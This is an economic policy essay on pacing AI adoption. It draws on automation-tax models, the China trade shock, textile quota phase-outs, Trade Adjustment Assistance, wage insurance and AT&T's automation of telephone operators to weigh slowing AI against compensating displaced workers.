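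The existing tax system is another reason to tax automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxed labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, but software and equipment at only 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. A firm can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no cheaper before tax. If other taxes stayed as they were, the best tax on automation would be 10.15 percent, and it would raise employment by 1.14 percent. If Congress set the taxes on labor and capital correctly, the automation tax would be unnecessary. This argument has little to do with the speed of automation, and the tax would remain for as long as the tax system favored machines over workers.

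Only one of these models, in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), deals specifically with AI. It divides workers into cognitive and manual, and assumes that AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay. At first, this narrows a gap that the government already wants to narrow, so the best policy is to subsidize AI. Once cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs, the best policy is to tax AI instead. A universal basic income doesn't change this result. The model gives no tax rate, but it suggests a sign to watch for, such as laid-off office workers applying to become electricians.

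### Do these results carry over to AI?

The models differ less in the size of the tax than in the reason for it, and the reason determines how long the tax should last. If workers are slow to move or can't borrow, the tax can end once they have settled elsewhere, but if they can't move at all, it has to last until they retire. In most of the models, whether a tax is worthwhile also depends on value judgments. Beraja and Zorzi's model depends on them least, but its estimated gain is small.

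The best tax on AI could be higher than these estimates, for two reasons. First, Lehr and Restrepo leave out the crowding when many people retrain at once, which they consider an important argument for gradualism. Second, the decline of routine jobs took decades, and Beraja and Zorzi find larger gains from slowing automation when the pay gap between occupations opens faster than it did then.

The best tax could also be lower. Beraja and Zorzi point out that AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. If so, their argument applies less to an experienced lawyer than to a cashier. Lehr and Restrepo assume that firms would adopt the technology at the right speed without a tax. If firms instead wait to learn from each other's mistakes, there is a case for subsidizing adoption, and any tax would have to be weighed against the subsidy.

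The choice may depend most on how widely AI displaces workers. Lehr and Restrepo prefer a tax on machines to higher benefits because automation has disrupted only a minority of workers, so most of the money from a general program would go to other people. If AI displaced people across much of the economy, general benefits would reach more of those who needed them. That would strengthen the case for compensation relative to a tax, although compensation would also cost more.

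AI is also harder to tax selectively than a welding robot. In the economic models, the tax falls on machines that replace workers, and Lehr and Restrepo exclude technologies that make skilled workers more productive. But an employer can use the same AI system to help one worker and replace another, and a tax on using it would discourage both uses. Most firms that have adopted AI say they mainly use it to help workers, so much of the tax would fall on uses that the economic models give no reason to slow.

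The models describe young workers poorly. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, each new generation starts in jobs that automation has not disrupted, and in Beraja and Zorzi's, newcomers can enter any occupation. Yet the clearest effect of AI in the United States so far has been on the hiring of people in their early twenties. A tax that raised pay for experienced staff would do little for graduates who can't get hired, unless it also led firms to keep their entry-level jobs.

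Most of these models also assume that displaced workers can move to better jobs. Pay rises in the jobs that machines can't do, and the tax helps workers get by until they move into them. If AI could eventually do most of those jobs too, a temporary tax would only postpone workers' losses, and they would need a lasting share of what the machines produced.

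## What the China shock shows about speed

Between 1991 and 2007, yearly American imports from China grew from $26 billion to $330 billion in 2007 dollars. Economists expected some factory workers to lose their jobs and thought most of them would find new ones in a large, flexible labor market, but many did not. Sperling and others now cite the China shock as a reason to slow AI. There is strong evidence that the shock did lasting harm, but much weaker evidence that its speed was the cause.

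China began opening to foreign trade in earnest in 1992. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) recount in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that China's rise gained force after the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001.

### Comparing places by what they made

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties linked by people's journeys to work. Two zones with equally many factory jobs could face very different competition, because China exported far more furniture and toys than aircraft. The study measured each zone's exposure as

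exposure of zone i = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of people in zone i who work in industry j, Lⱼ is the industry's national workforce, ΔMⱼ is the growth in imports of its goods from China, and Lᵢ is the zone's total number of workers. Suppose a zone with 50,000 workers has 2 percent of the country's furniture workers. If furniture imports from China grow by $5 billion, the zone's share is $100 million, or $2,000 per worker.

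Comparing this measure directly with job losses would understate the damage, because a housing boom can raise both furniture imports and furniture jobs. Autor and colleagues therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of import growth that came from China's rising productivity and falling trade barriers. They also found no consistent sign that the exposed places had already been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

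Between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure faced about $1,000 more in imports per worker than a zone at the 25th. The table gives the estimated effects of an extra $1,000 in imports per worker over a decade.

| Outcome in the zone | Effect |
|---|---|
| Share of working-age people with a manufacturing job | Down 0.60 points |
| Share of working-age people with any job | Down 0.77 points |
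| The same, for people with no college education | Down 1.11 points |
| The same, for people with at least some college | Down 0.42 points |
| Average weekly earnings | Down 0.8 percent |
| Household wage income per working-age adult | Down $549 a year |
| Government benefits per resident | Up $58 a year |

About three-quarters of the fall in employment came from people leaving the labor force, and the rest from higher unemployment. Roughly one person went onto federal disability benefits for every ten who lost work. Average pay in manufacturing hardly changed, possibly because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first. Pay fell for local workers outside manufacturing, probably because former factory workers were competing for their jobs and residents had less to spend.

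### The places recovered more than the workers

China's export boom was over by about 2010. Its manufacturing exports had been growing 8.4 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, but over the next eight years they grew slightly more slowly than the rest of the world's. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) examines whether the places exposed to Chinese competition recovered after the boom ended. In 2019, they still had lower employment rates and incomes than less exposed places. The study attributes 55 percent of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population since 2000 to Chinese competition. Of that loss, 86 percent showed up as a lower overall employment rate, which means most of the people affected did not move into other work. According to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), the effects worsened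 until 2013 and then persisted.

These studies compared places at different dates, but the people living in a place change. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) linked employer records with census data to follow the same workers from 2000 to 2019. It estimates that by 2019, a zone one standard deviation more exposed than another had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4 percent of its original working-age population but gained other jobs equal to 3.5 percent. The more exposed zone therefore had more jobs than it would otherwise have had, and the whole net gain came after 2010. The share of adults in work was still about one percentage point lower, because the population had grown even more than the number of jobs.

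Most of the new jobs were in health care, education, shops and restaurants, which tend to pay less than manufacturing. They went largely to women, graduates, Hispanic Americans and immigrants, many of whom had been children in 2000. By 2010, the original factory workers' employment rate was about one percentage point below that of similar workers in less exposed zones. That gap had mostly closed by 2019, but the low- and middle-paid workers among them were less likely to have reached a high-paying job. They were also less likely to be working in another zone, the opposite of what economists had expected.

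Much of manufacturing's decline came from reduced hiring. Far fewer young men without degrees took factory jobs, similar to the fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Data on the original workers would not have shown this loss, and data on local employment in 2019 would not have shown the harm to those workers. A government that wanted to know whether workers had adjusted to AI would need to follow both existing workers and young people entering the job market.

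### Lower prices and the national total

All these estimates measure how places exposed to Chinese competition did relative to others. If cheap Chinese parts led firms across the country to hire more people, every place would gain and the comparison would miss the gain. The 2013 study estimates that Chinese competition cost the country about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, but that figure assumes that differences between places add up to a national loss. MIT's *Q&A* with Autor puts the loss at 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs of all kinds by 2011. Ugolini and Verma (2025) modeled the links between local economies, such as one region's factories buying parts from another's, and found that including them reduces the estimated effect.

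Consumers also gained from cheaper goods. Standard trade models imply that the country as a whole gained a little from China's opening. The economists Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager found that prices fell about ten times as much as such models predict, and put the benefit to consumers at about $400,000 for each displaced job. On that estimate, the winners could have compensated the losers many times over, but they didn't. Autor and colleagues calculate that even with price effects this large, real incomes fell in a substantial number of commuting zones. They also say that few economists would see their results as a case for more trade protection.

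### Was it the speed?

The China shock was not especially fast by national standards. The 2013 study's estimate for 2000 to 2007 works out at 140,000 manufacturing jobs lost a year. US employers attributed about as many job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, although that figure counts announced cuts, while the China shock figure is a net loss of jobs. Layoffs and closures eliminate about 30 million American jobs each year even outside recessions, according to *AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. The country as a whole was far from the limit of how many people it could return to work.

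The China shock hit some towns much harder than others. One think tank calculated that the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure. When a furniture town's factories close, the people laid off compete for the same few openings, and local shops lose customers just as more people need work in them. Cutting national interest rates does little for a problem confined to a few places.

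The 2013 study also allows a rough test of speed. Exposure to Chinese imports grew about 60 percent faster per year between 2000 and 2007 than in the 1990s. If speed made imports more harmful, each additional $1,000 of imports per worker should have destroyed more factory jobs in the second period. In the simplest analysis, it reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.89 percentage points in the 1990s and 0.72 points after 2000, a difference well within the margin of error. These estimates measure how many jobs disappeared, but they provide little evidence about how long people then took to find work, which is the delay that crowding should lengthen.

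Other rich countries faced a similar surge in imports. Autor and colleagues note in the 2025 study that Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States because they greatly expanded their own exports to China. Hiring at other factories reduced the damage from fast import growth.

The 2021 study also found worse outcomes in zones with few graduates and a narrow range of industries. In The New Bazaar's podcast interview *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026), Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, points out that Raleigh and San Jose were among the most exposed places and "did just fine". San Jose is an unusually favorable example because it had Silicon Valley, and the 2025 study excludes it as an outlier.

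Concentration and low mobility therefore explain the damage better than speed does. Slower import growth could still have helped the worst-hit towns, because more workers might have retired before their factories closed and new employers would have had more time to arrive. But recovery took more than a decade, so a delay of two or three years would probably have made little difference. A better test of whether speed mattered would compare towns where import competition rose to the same level at different speeds.

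### In Brazil, the losses kept growing

Brazil cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s. *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) found that the effect on earnings in the regions with the largest tariff cuts was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. The losses began to level off only in the late 2000s. In most economic models, the harm would instead have faded as people left for better-paid places and firms arrived to hire cheaper workers.

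In the study's explanation, capital moves slowly. Owners rarely scrap a working factory as soon as a tariff falls, but they may not replace its machines when they wear out. As factories close, nearby firms lose suppliers, customers and trained workers, so more of them close or leave. Few people move away. *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2015), an earlier version of the work, followed individuals as well as regions. Many people in the hardest-hit regions first stopped working and eventually found informal jobs, which lack the legal protections of registered employment.

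Brazil's experience complicates both sides of the argument about pace. It cut tariffs quickly, but the damage built up slowly, so phasing in the cuts might only have postponed much of the decline. The long delay also gave governments time to attract new employers to these regions, if they had known what was coming, but early data would have badly understated the eventual damage. A policy of slowing AI only after the harm passed a threshold could fail in the same way, because the worst losses might come years after firms had made the decisions that caused them.

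### Ten years' notice for the textile industry

Governments have tried to pace imports, and one of the longest phase-outs of import limits was in textiles. For decades, rich countries limited clothing and fabric imports with quotas for each exporting country. In 1995, they began to remove the quotas under a ten-year WTO agreement. Each importing country had to free products that made up 16 percent of its 1990 import volume at the start, another 17 percent in 1998, 18 percent in 2002 and the remaining 49 percent on January 1, 2005.

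That left half of the change to the last day on paper and more in practice, because importing countries could choose which products to free first. The United States began mostly with goods it had barely restricted and kept the quotas that mattered most until the end. This was close to the reverse of the path that came out best for Colombia in Lehr and Restrepo's model, which was a large cut at the start and a slow decline afterward.

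American clothing firms used the ten-year phase-out of import quotas largely to move sewing abroad. The schedule did not limit how fast they could cut jobs. Employment in US apparel manufacturing fell from roughly 800,000 in 1995 to 250,000 in 2005, and most of the jobs had gone before the last quotas were lifted. Quotas on Asian goods did little to stop production from moving to Mexico and the Caribbean, which had preferential access to the American market. Employment fell by an average of about 11 percent a year, more than the 8 or 9 percent that retirements and resignations could have covered among long-serving workers around Pittsburgh.

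The quotas still ended abruptly, even though everyone had known the date for a decade. James Harrigan and Geoffrey Barrows found that prices of previously restricted Chinese goods fell by 38 percent in 2005. Imports surged, and by the end of the year the United States had negotiated new limits on many Chinese products that lasted until the end of 2008. If a government delayed AI in an occupation and then lifted the restriction all at once, employers could spend the delay preparing to replace people on the first day. Loosening the limit every year would make such an abrupt end less likely, and would show early on whether workers were moving to other work.

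### The brake that presidents rarely used

For twelve years after China joined the WTO, the terms of its entry let other members restrict imports of a Chinese product if a surge disrupted their market. The standard of proof was lower than for ordinary emergency tariffs. Sperling wants to imitate this "anti-surge" provision for AI. In the United States, a firm or union had to petition the International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency. If the commission found disruption, the president decided what to do.

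American producers and unions brought seven cases. The commission rejected two, on brake parts and mattress springs. It supported the other five, but President Bush refused relief in four, those on wire coat hangers, iron pipe fittings, steel pipe and a part for mobility scooters. He generally argued that other countries would replace the Chinese goods, or that the cost to American buyers would exceed the benefit to producers.

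In September 2009, President Obama approved the seventh request, from the United Steelworkers union, and imposed an extra 35 percent tariff on Chinese car and light-truck tires, falling to 30 and then 25 percent over three years. Gary Hufbauer and Sean Lowry of the Peterson Institute for International Economics estimated in *US Tire Tariffs* (2012) that this saved at most 1,200 jobs and cost consumers $1.1 billion in 2011, or at least $900,000 per job in that year alone. Much of the money went to tire makers in other countries, whose sales to the United States rose. Paying displaced tire workers directly would have been far cheaper, since even in the worst labor markets that Davis and von Wachter studied, men who lost their jobs gave up less than three years' pay over two decades.

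But the tire tariffs are a poor test of slowing a surge. They came when the China shock was nearly over, covered one product from one country, and were much higher than the temporary 5 to 10 percent import tax that Lehr and Restrepo calculate would have been best in the 1990s. The United States never used the anti-surge provision during the years when Chinese imports grew fastest. A provision that depends on a president's discretion may go unused when it would be most useful, because each request pits a few producers against many buyers and the total damage is not yet visible.

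### Are workers exposed to AI better placed?

The Economic Innovation Group argues that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that coped well with Chinese competition. It compares the 5 percent of workers most exposed to Chinese imports, about 6 million people, with several groups exposed to AI. The broadest group works in occupations where AI could at least halve the time needed for half or more of the tasks.

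| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5 percent | 27 percent |
| High school education or less | About 60 percent | 17 percent |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43 percent |
| Exposure in the ten most exposed zones | 5.8 times the average | 1.2 times the average |

The China shock hurt some workers much more than others. Over 16 years, the lowest-paid third of workers in exposed industries lost the equivalent of about 1.2 years of their initial earnings compared with similar workers elsewhere. The highest-paid third lost almost nothing, because they moved to other firms and industries in time. If AI displaces accountants and analysts in every large city, many of them should be able to move in time too.

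The best reply is that those workers could move to other industries. By the Economic Innovation Group's own count, 82 percent of Americans worked in industries with no measured exposure to Chinese imports. A well-paid engineer at a shoe company could take her skills to a firm that did not face that competition. AI can do similar tasks in many industries, so an accountant's most natural next job may be exposed too. Being spread across the country helps workers less if the jobs that use their skills are shrinking everywhere.

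Averages also hide the large number of less educated workers exposed to AI. If 27 percent of workers are exposed and 17 percent of those have no more than a high school education, that is nearly 5 percent of the workforce, or about 7 million people. The comparable group among those most exposed to Chinese imports was about 3.6 million. Many of these 7 million may keep their jobs, since exposure is not the same as job loss. But even if AI affected no college graduates, it could threaten more of the kind of workers who suffered most from the China shock than Chinese imports did.

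The think tank concedes that AI could arrive faster and displace more people than it expects. It thinks this is unlikely because data centers take time to build, and adds that lower interest rates work better against a nationwide slump than a local one. Both points have some merit, but lower interest rates increase spending in general, and might create openings for electricians without restoring demand for paralegals. The comparison of education levels also offers little reassurance to young graduates, who have degrees but lack experience, and whose hiring has already fallen in exposed occupations.

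### What a repeat would look like

The most direct evidence would be the earnings of laid-off office workers three or more years after they lost their jobs. If well-paid professionals had recovered but clerks and call-center staff were still far behind, the effects of AI would match the pattern of the China shock. If the professionals had not recovered either, the effects would be worse than that pattern, and the argument from education would fail.

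Researchers should also look at where displaced workers go next. Ozimek notes that the lowest-paid workers in the China shock often moved to other industries that were just as exposed to Chinese imports. Office workers would face the same problem if they moved from one automated occupation to another, losing pay each time.

Layoffs could also be more geographically concentrated than exposure to AI. Accountants work everywhere, but a company may keep its call center or claims office in one small city. If AI led companies to close several such offices in one city, falling employment in its shops and restaurants would be an early sign that the damage was spreading as it did in the furniture towns.

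## How well trade adjustment assistance worked

Opponents of pacing would rather pay displaced workers than slow AI deployment. The largest American program of this kind was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which for six decades offered income support and retraining to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It never reached most of them, and the two best-known studies differ on whether it helped those it did reach.

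### A concession to win support for free trade

*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026) traces trade adjustment assistance (TAA) to 1954, when the president of the steelworkers' union proposed it to a government commission, which voted it down 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy took up the idea, and Congress created TAA in 1962 as part of a law that allowed lower tariffs. Together with unemployment insurance, TAA could pay up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks during training.

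The law required proof that a trade agreement had led to the imports and that the imports were the major cause of the job loss. Officials interpreted this so strictly that they approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. After Congress loosened the test in 1974, 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81 percent to below 15 percent. Congress expanded the program again in 2002 and 2009, but never guaranteed that it would continue.

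### Getting help took many steps

Workers could get help only after three or more of them, their employer, a union or a state career center petitioned the Labor Department within a year of the job loss. An investigator in Washington decided whether the cause was imports, a move of production abroad, or the loss of business with a firm hurt by either. Approval covered everyone who lost a job at that plant over about three years. The state then got the workers' names from the employer and wrote to them, but they still had to apply individually and meet deadlines for starting training.

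The benefits were substantial for workers who received them. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) puts the median at $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year for extended unemployment benefits. But *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) found that only about half of eligible workers received any significant benefit, and only about half of those received training paid for by TAA. Roughly three-quarters of eligible workers therefore never took the training that was the program's main purpose.

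Many other workers hurt by trade never became eligible. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft compares these figures with estimates that Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the same decade. In 2010, Congress provided nearly $1 billion for an estimated 230,000 qualified workers, or about $4,300 each. The workers in Hyman's study had earned about $27,000 a year before losing their jobs, and people displaced in mass layoffs typically lose one to three years' pay over two decades.

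TAA has been closed to new groups of workers since July 1, 2022, when its legal authority lapsed. Congress still funds benefits for people who were already receiving them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) reports that by March 2025, the department had 1,147 pending petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it had no power to decide. Representative Linda Sánchez introduced a bill to revive the program in March 2026. Its supporters expected it to struggle in Congress, according to Independent Media Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Bring Back Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2026).

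### One study found that participants lost money

The Labor Department paid two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, to evaluate the program under the 2002 rules. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) followed participants who had lost their jobs, mostly in 2005 or 2006, and compared them with manufacturing workers from similar areas who claimed unemployment insurance but did not qualify for TAA. It matched the groups on age, education, past earnings, time in the job and many other characteristics.

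| | TAA participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Received education or training | 66 percent | 27 percent |
| Average time in education or training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Average time worked in the fourth year | 33 weeks | 35 weeks |

As expected, participants earned much less than the comparison group while they trained. But they still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. Older participants and those who received income support without training did worst. Among people who had trained for an occupation and had a job in the fourth year, only 37 percent worked in that occupation.

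D'Amico and Schochet estimate that the program's costs to society exceeded its benefits by $53,802 per participant. About half of that loss fell on the participants, whose extra benefits did not make up for the wages they gave up. To avoid a net loss, they would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. The estimate leaves out any benefit from making freer trade politically easier to achieve, which could be large.

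The results look better when participants are compared with people who had used up their regular unemployment benefits. Participants earned about the same as this group in the fourth year and worked about three weeks more. But the group leaves out the most successful job seekers, because people who find a job quickly never use up those benefits. The evaluators treat the two comparisons as lower and upper bounds on the program's effect.

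### Another study found large gains that faded

Hyman compared workers whose cases went to different investigators, some of whom approved petitions much more readily than others. Suppose one investigator approves 70 of every 100 workers and another approves 50, in otherwise similar cases. If the first group earns an average of $10,000 more over the next ten years, the 20 additional approvals must account for the whole $1 million difference, or $50,000 per approval. The method works only if lenient investigators did not get workers with better prospects. The department assigned cases mainly by workload and by experience with an industry, so Hyman compared investigators within narrow industries and checked that workers' earlier characteristics did not predict who handled their case.

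The study used Census Bureau records on about 300,000 displaced workers. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and a third from higher pay. In areas with high unemployment, approval also made workers 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

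The yearly gains had disappeared by the tenth year, except in states where training lasted longer. Hyman suspects that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. The program's return to society was between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, depending on how much the taxes that paid for it harmed the economy.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hidden differences between the people compared are probably part of the explanation. When Hyman compared approved workers directly with rejected ones, the approved workers earned $964 a year less after the training period. When Hyman used the differences between investigators instead, the estimate became a gain of $10,256 a year. The Mathematica evaluation could match workers only on observable characteristics, and someone who expects to find a job soon has little reason to sign up for a year of training. If participants had worse prospects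 from the start, the evaluation would have overstated the losses the program caused.

The evaluation's timing was also unlucky. About half of the trainees finished after the Great Recession had begun, while many people in the comparison group had returned to work before it. The four-year follow-up may also have been too short to show the benefits of training that often took up much of the first two years. Hyman's records covered two decades, so a single recession affected the results less.

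The two studies also cover different workers. Hyman's results come from borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator could change the outcome, and mostly from stand-alone factories and people earning less than $50,000 a year. The results may not apply to workers with a clear-cut claim, and are even less likely to apply to accountants.

Hyman's method deals better with hidden differences, so retraining probably helped some workers. The size of the effect is harder to believe, because a gain of $10,256 a year is 38 percent of what these workers earned before losing their jobs, and many of those approved never enrolled. The annual figure also leaves out the years after a person's last recorded job. The ten-year total counts those years as zero earnings, so it is the more cautious estimate.

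### Wage insurance got people back to work sooner

TAA offered workers aged 50 and over wage insurance as an alternative to training. It paid up to half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total. A machinist who went from a $40,000 job to a $30,000 one could receive $5,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the minimum age of 50 for wage insurance to measure its effect. People who lose a job just before turning 50 are much like those who lose one just after, so a sudden difference in employment at that age should reflect the insurance. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. The study therefore subtracted the change in employment at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed, who faced the same disability rules but could not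 get wage insurance.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630, and eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. Eligible workers earned more mainly because they spent less time out of work. There was little sign that the insurance pushed people into worse jobs or helped them move to different industries.

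The program more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. This is some of the best evidence for compensation, since most ways of helping displaced workers cost money. But the savings might be smaller elsewhere. Workers just under 50 could still get TAA's long unemployment benefits, and a program for people without such benefits would have less to save. Hyman and colleagues also warn that their calculation may not hold for a much larger program, because if millions of people returned to work sooner, some would take jobs that other job seekers would have found.

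Trials abroad were less encouraging. *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) reports on a Canadian experiment in the mid-1990s that offered a random sample of displaced workers 75 percent of the difference between their old and new pay for two years. To qualify, they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few did, and the effects were modest. Germany offered workers aged 50 and over half the difference in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job. When researchers there tested the effect of telling people about the program, more people knew about it afterward but few more used it, so the estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

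The rules may explain much of the contrast with the United States. More than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found new work took longer than 26 weeks, so Canada's deadline would have excluded them. Such a deadline would exclude the most people when jobs are scarce, which is when an AI program would matter most.

### Retraining for jobs that last

According to Hyman, the jobs TAA trainees most often aimed for between 2001 and 2007 included computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. AI can now do much of the work in the first three.

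Sectoral training programs work with employers to prepare people for jobs that are already in demand locally. They combine occupational skills with coaching, help finding a job and support with problems outside the classroom. Leibenluft cites a considerable body of research that finds large and lasting benefits for participants, a much better record than federal training for displaced workers has in general. The programs are intensive and relatively expensive, and they depend on employers having vacancies. They could move a laid-off clerk into a job as a hospital technician only if a hospital needed more technicians.

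### Deciding who qualifies

TAA investigators also had trouble telling which job losses were due to trade. About 80 percent of the workers in Hyman's data had investigators who approved between 20 and 80 percent of their cases, which suggests that few cases were clear-cut. Similar workers could get different decisions depending on which investigator handled their case. Tracing a job loss to AI would be harder still, because imports, unlike AI use, are recorded at customs.

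Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that OpenAI's proposed aid for particular industries could repeat TAA's mistake, and argues for expanding help for all unemployed workers instead. Leibenluft would also make most help universal, partly because it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI more than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason. Universal help would cost more, but it would start sooner.

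Even a universal program for displaced workers would miss young people who cannot get a first job, since they have no layoff to report and no previous wage to insure. Sectoral training could include them.

### Would better help make slowing unnecessary?

Wage insurance mainly shortens the time people spend out of work and does much less to make up for lower pay afterward. Suppose someone earning $50,000 has to take a job at $37,500. That 25 percent cut is about the long-term loss in the Pennsylvania study of mass layoffs. TAA's wage insurance would have paid $10,000 in total, while the lost pay would come to $125,000 over ten years. Training could make up more of the loss if Hyman's estimate is right, but trainees have to live on reduced incomes first.

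Payments can expand quickly if the law allows it, as TAA payments did in 1980. New programs start more slowly. When wage insurance began under the 2002 law, states had to change their computer systems, and few workers knew it existed. Training takes longest to expand. After Congress enlarged TAA in 2009, during a deep recession, workers faced long waiting lists for courses. Participants in the Mathematica evaluation spent an average of about 80 weeks in TAA.

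Whether compensation can replace a slowdown therefore depends on how many people lose their jobs at once. The job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 equaled only about a fifth of the workers TAA approved in 1980. A well-run program could help that many people without any limit on AI. But even the slower transition in Levy Yeyati's model would, at its peak, displace six times as many people a year as TAA approved in its busiest year, and most of them would need new jobs as well as money.

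At that scale, payments would help people after a layoff, whereas a slower pace would prevent some of the layoffs. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also makes this point. A slower pace would also give colleges and employers time to add training places, though someone would have to pay for them.

Wage insurance does not require delaying AI deployment. Congress could pass it before large numbers of people lose their jobs, and it would cost little if few people claimed it. The American evidence comes from people close to 50, so a version for younger workers would need testing first.

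## What earlier waves of automation show

Some occupations have shrunk slowly and others fast, which gives some evidence on whether a slower pace helps workers. Few of the people who set the pace did so to help them. AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators, mostly for technical reasons, and handloom weaving declined slowly because weavers accepted less and less pay. Dockworkers on the American West Coast and in Britain won protection as machines arrived. Germany paid heavily to close its coal mines slowly, while Britain closed most of its mines within a decade.

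### AT&T replaced its operators one city at a time

In early telephone systems, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women had this job in 1920. Their main employer was AT&T, the largest employer in the country. Mechanical switches, which let callers dial for themselves, had existed since 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It finished the changeover to dial in 1978, on an island off California.

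Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, give two main reasons for the delay. Almost all of AT&T's other operations, including billing, had developed around the operators, so the company had to change much of its business first. The machines were also profitable only in large markets, where each new subscriber made manual switching more complicated. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, puts more weight on operators' wages, which rose steeply around the First World War. In both accounts, AT&T chose how fast to automate based on its own costs.

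Demand for calls grew so much that the number of telephone operators kept rising for decades after the machines arrived. Price estimates that there were about 178,000 operators in 1920, 342,000 in the middle of the century and 40,000 in 1984.

In any one city, however, the change was sudden. AT&T's regional companies spent two or three years preparing each exchange, including getting regulators' approval and handing out dial telephones. Then they cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment within minutes. Neighboring cities could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

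The long preparation gave managers time to plan for their staff, and high turnover helped, with up to 40 percent of operators leaving each year. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring would go from 100 operators to 22 in three years, close to the 80 percent cut AT&T expected in large cities. But the old switchboard needed a full staff until the changeover, so managers could not simply stop hiring.

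As dial telephones replaced operators, telephone companies moved some of them to other jobs and asked local businesses to hire others. The former operators in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would not have to join the unemployed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Telephone Operators Spend Busy Day Following Inauguration of Dial Telephones in Cambridge* (1934). But in a Labor Department survey of 78 displaced operators in two other cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and about a third had neither. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

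### Experienced operators lost more than the next generation

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) provides the best evidence on what happened to these women. It covers 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched to dial by 1940. Historians usually lose track of women in old census records because so many changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used amateur genealogists' online family trees to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with similar working women in her neighborhood, then checked whether operators fared worse in cities that had switched.

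| Effect of the switch by the next census | All operators | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | Down 8 to 9 points | Down 12 to 14 points |
| In any paid work | Down about 4 points | Down about 7 points |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those still working | Up 10 points | Up 6 to 9 points |

Older operators had the most to lose because many had made the job a career. Younger ones often planned to leave within a few years anyway. Former operators were somewhat more likely to move away from cities that had automated the work.

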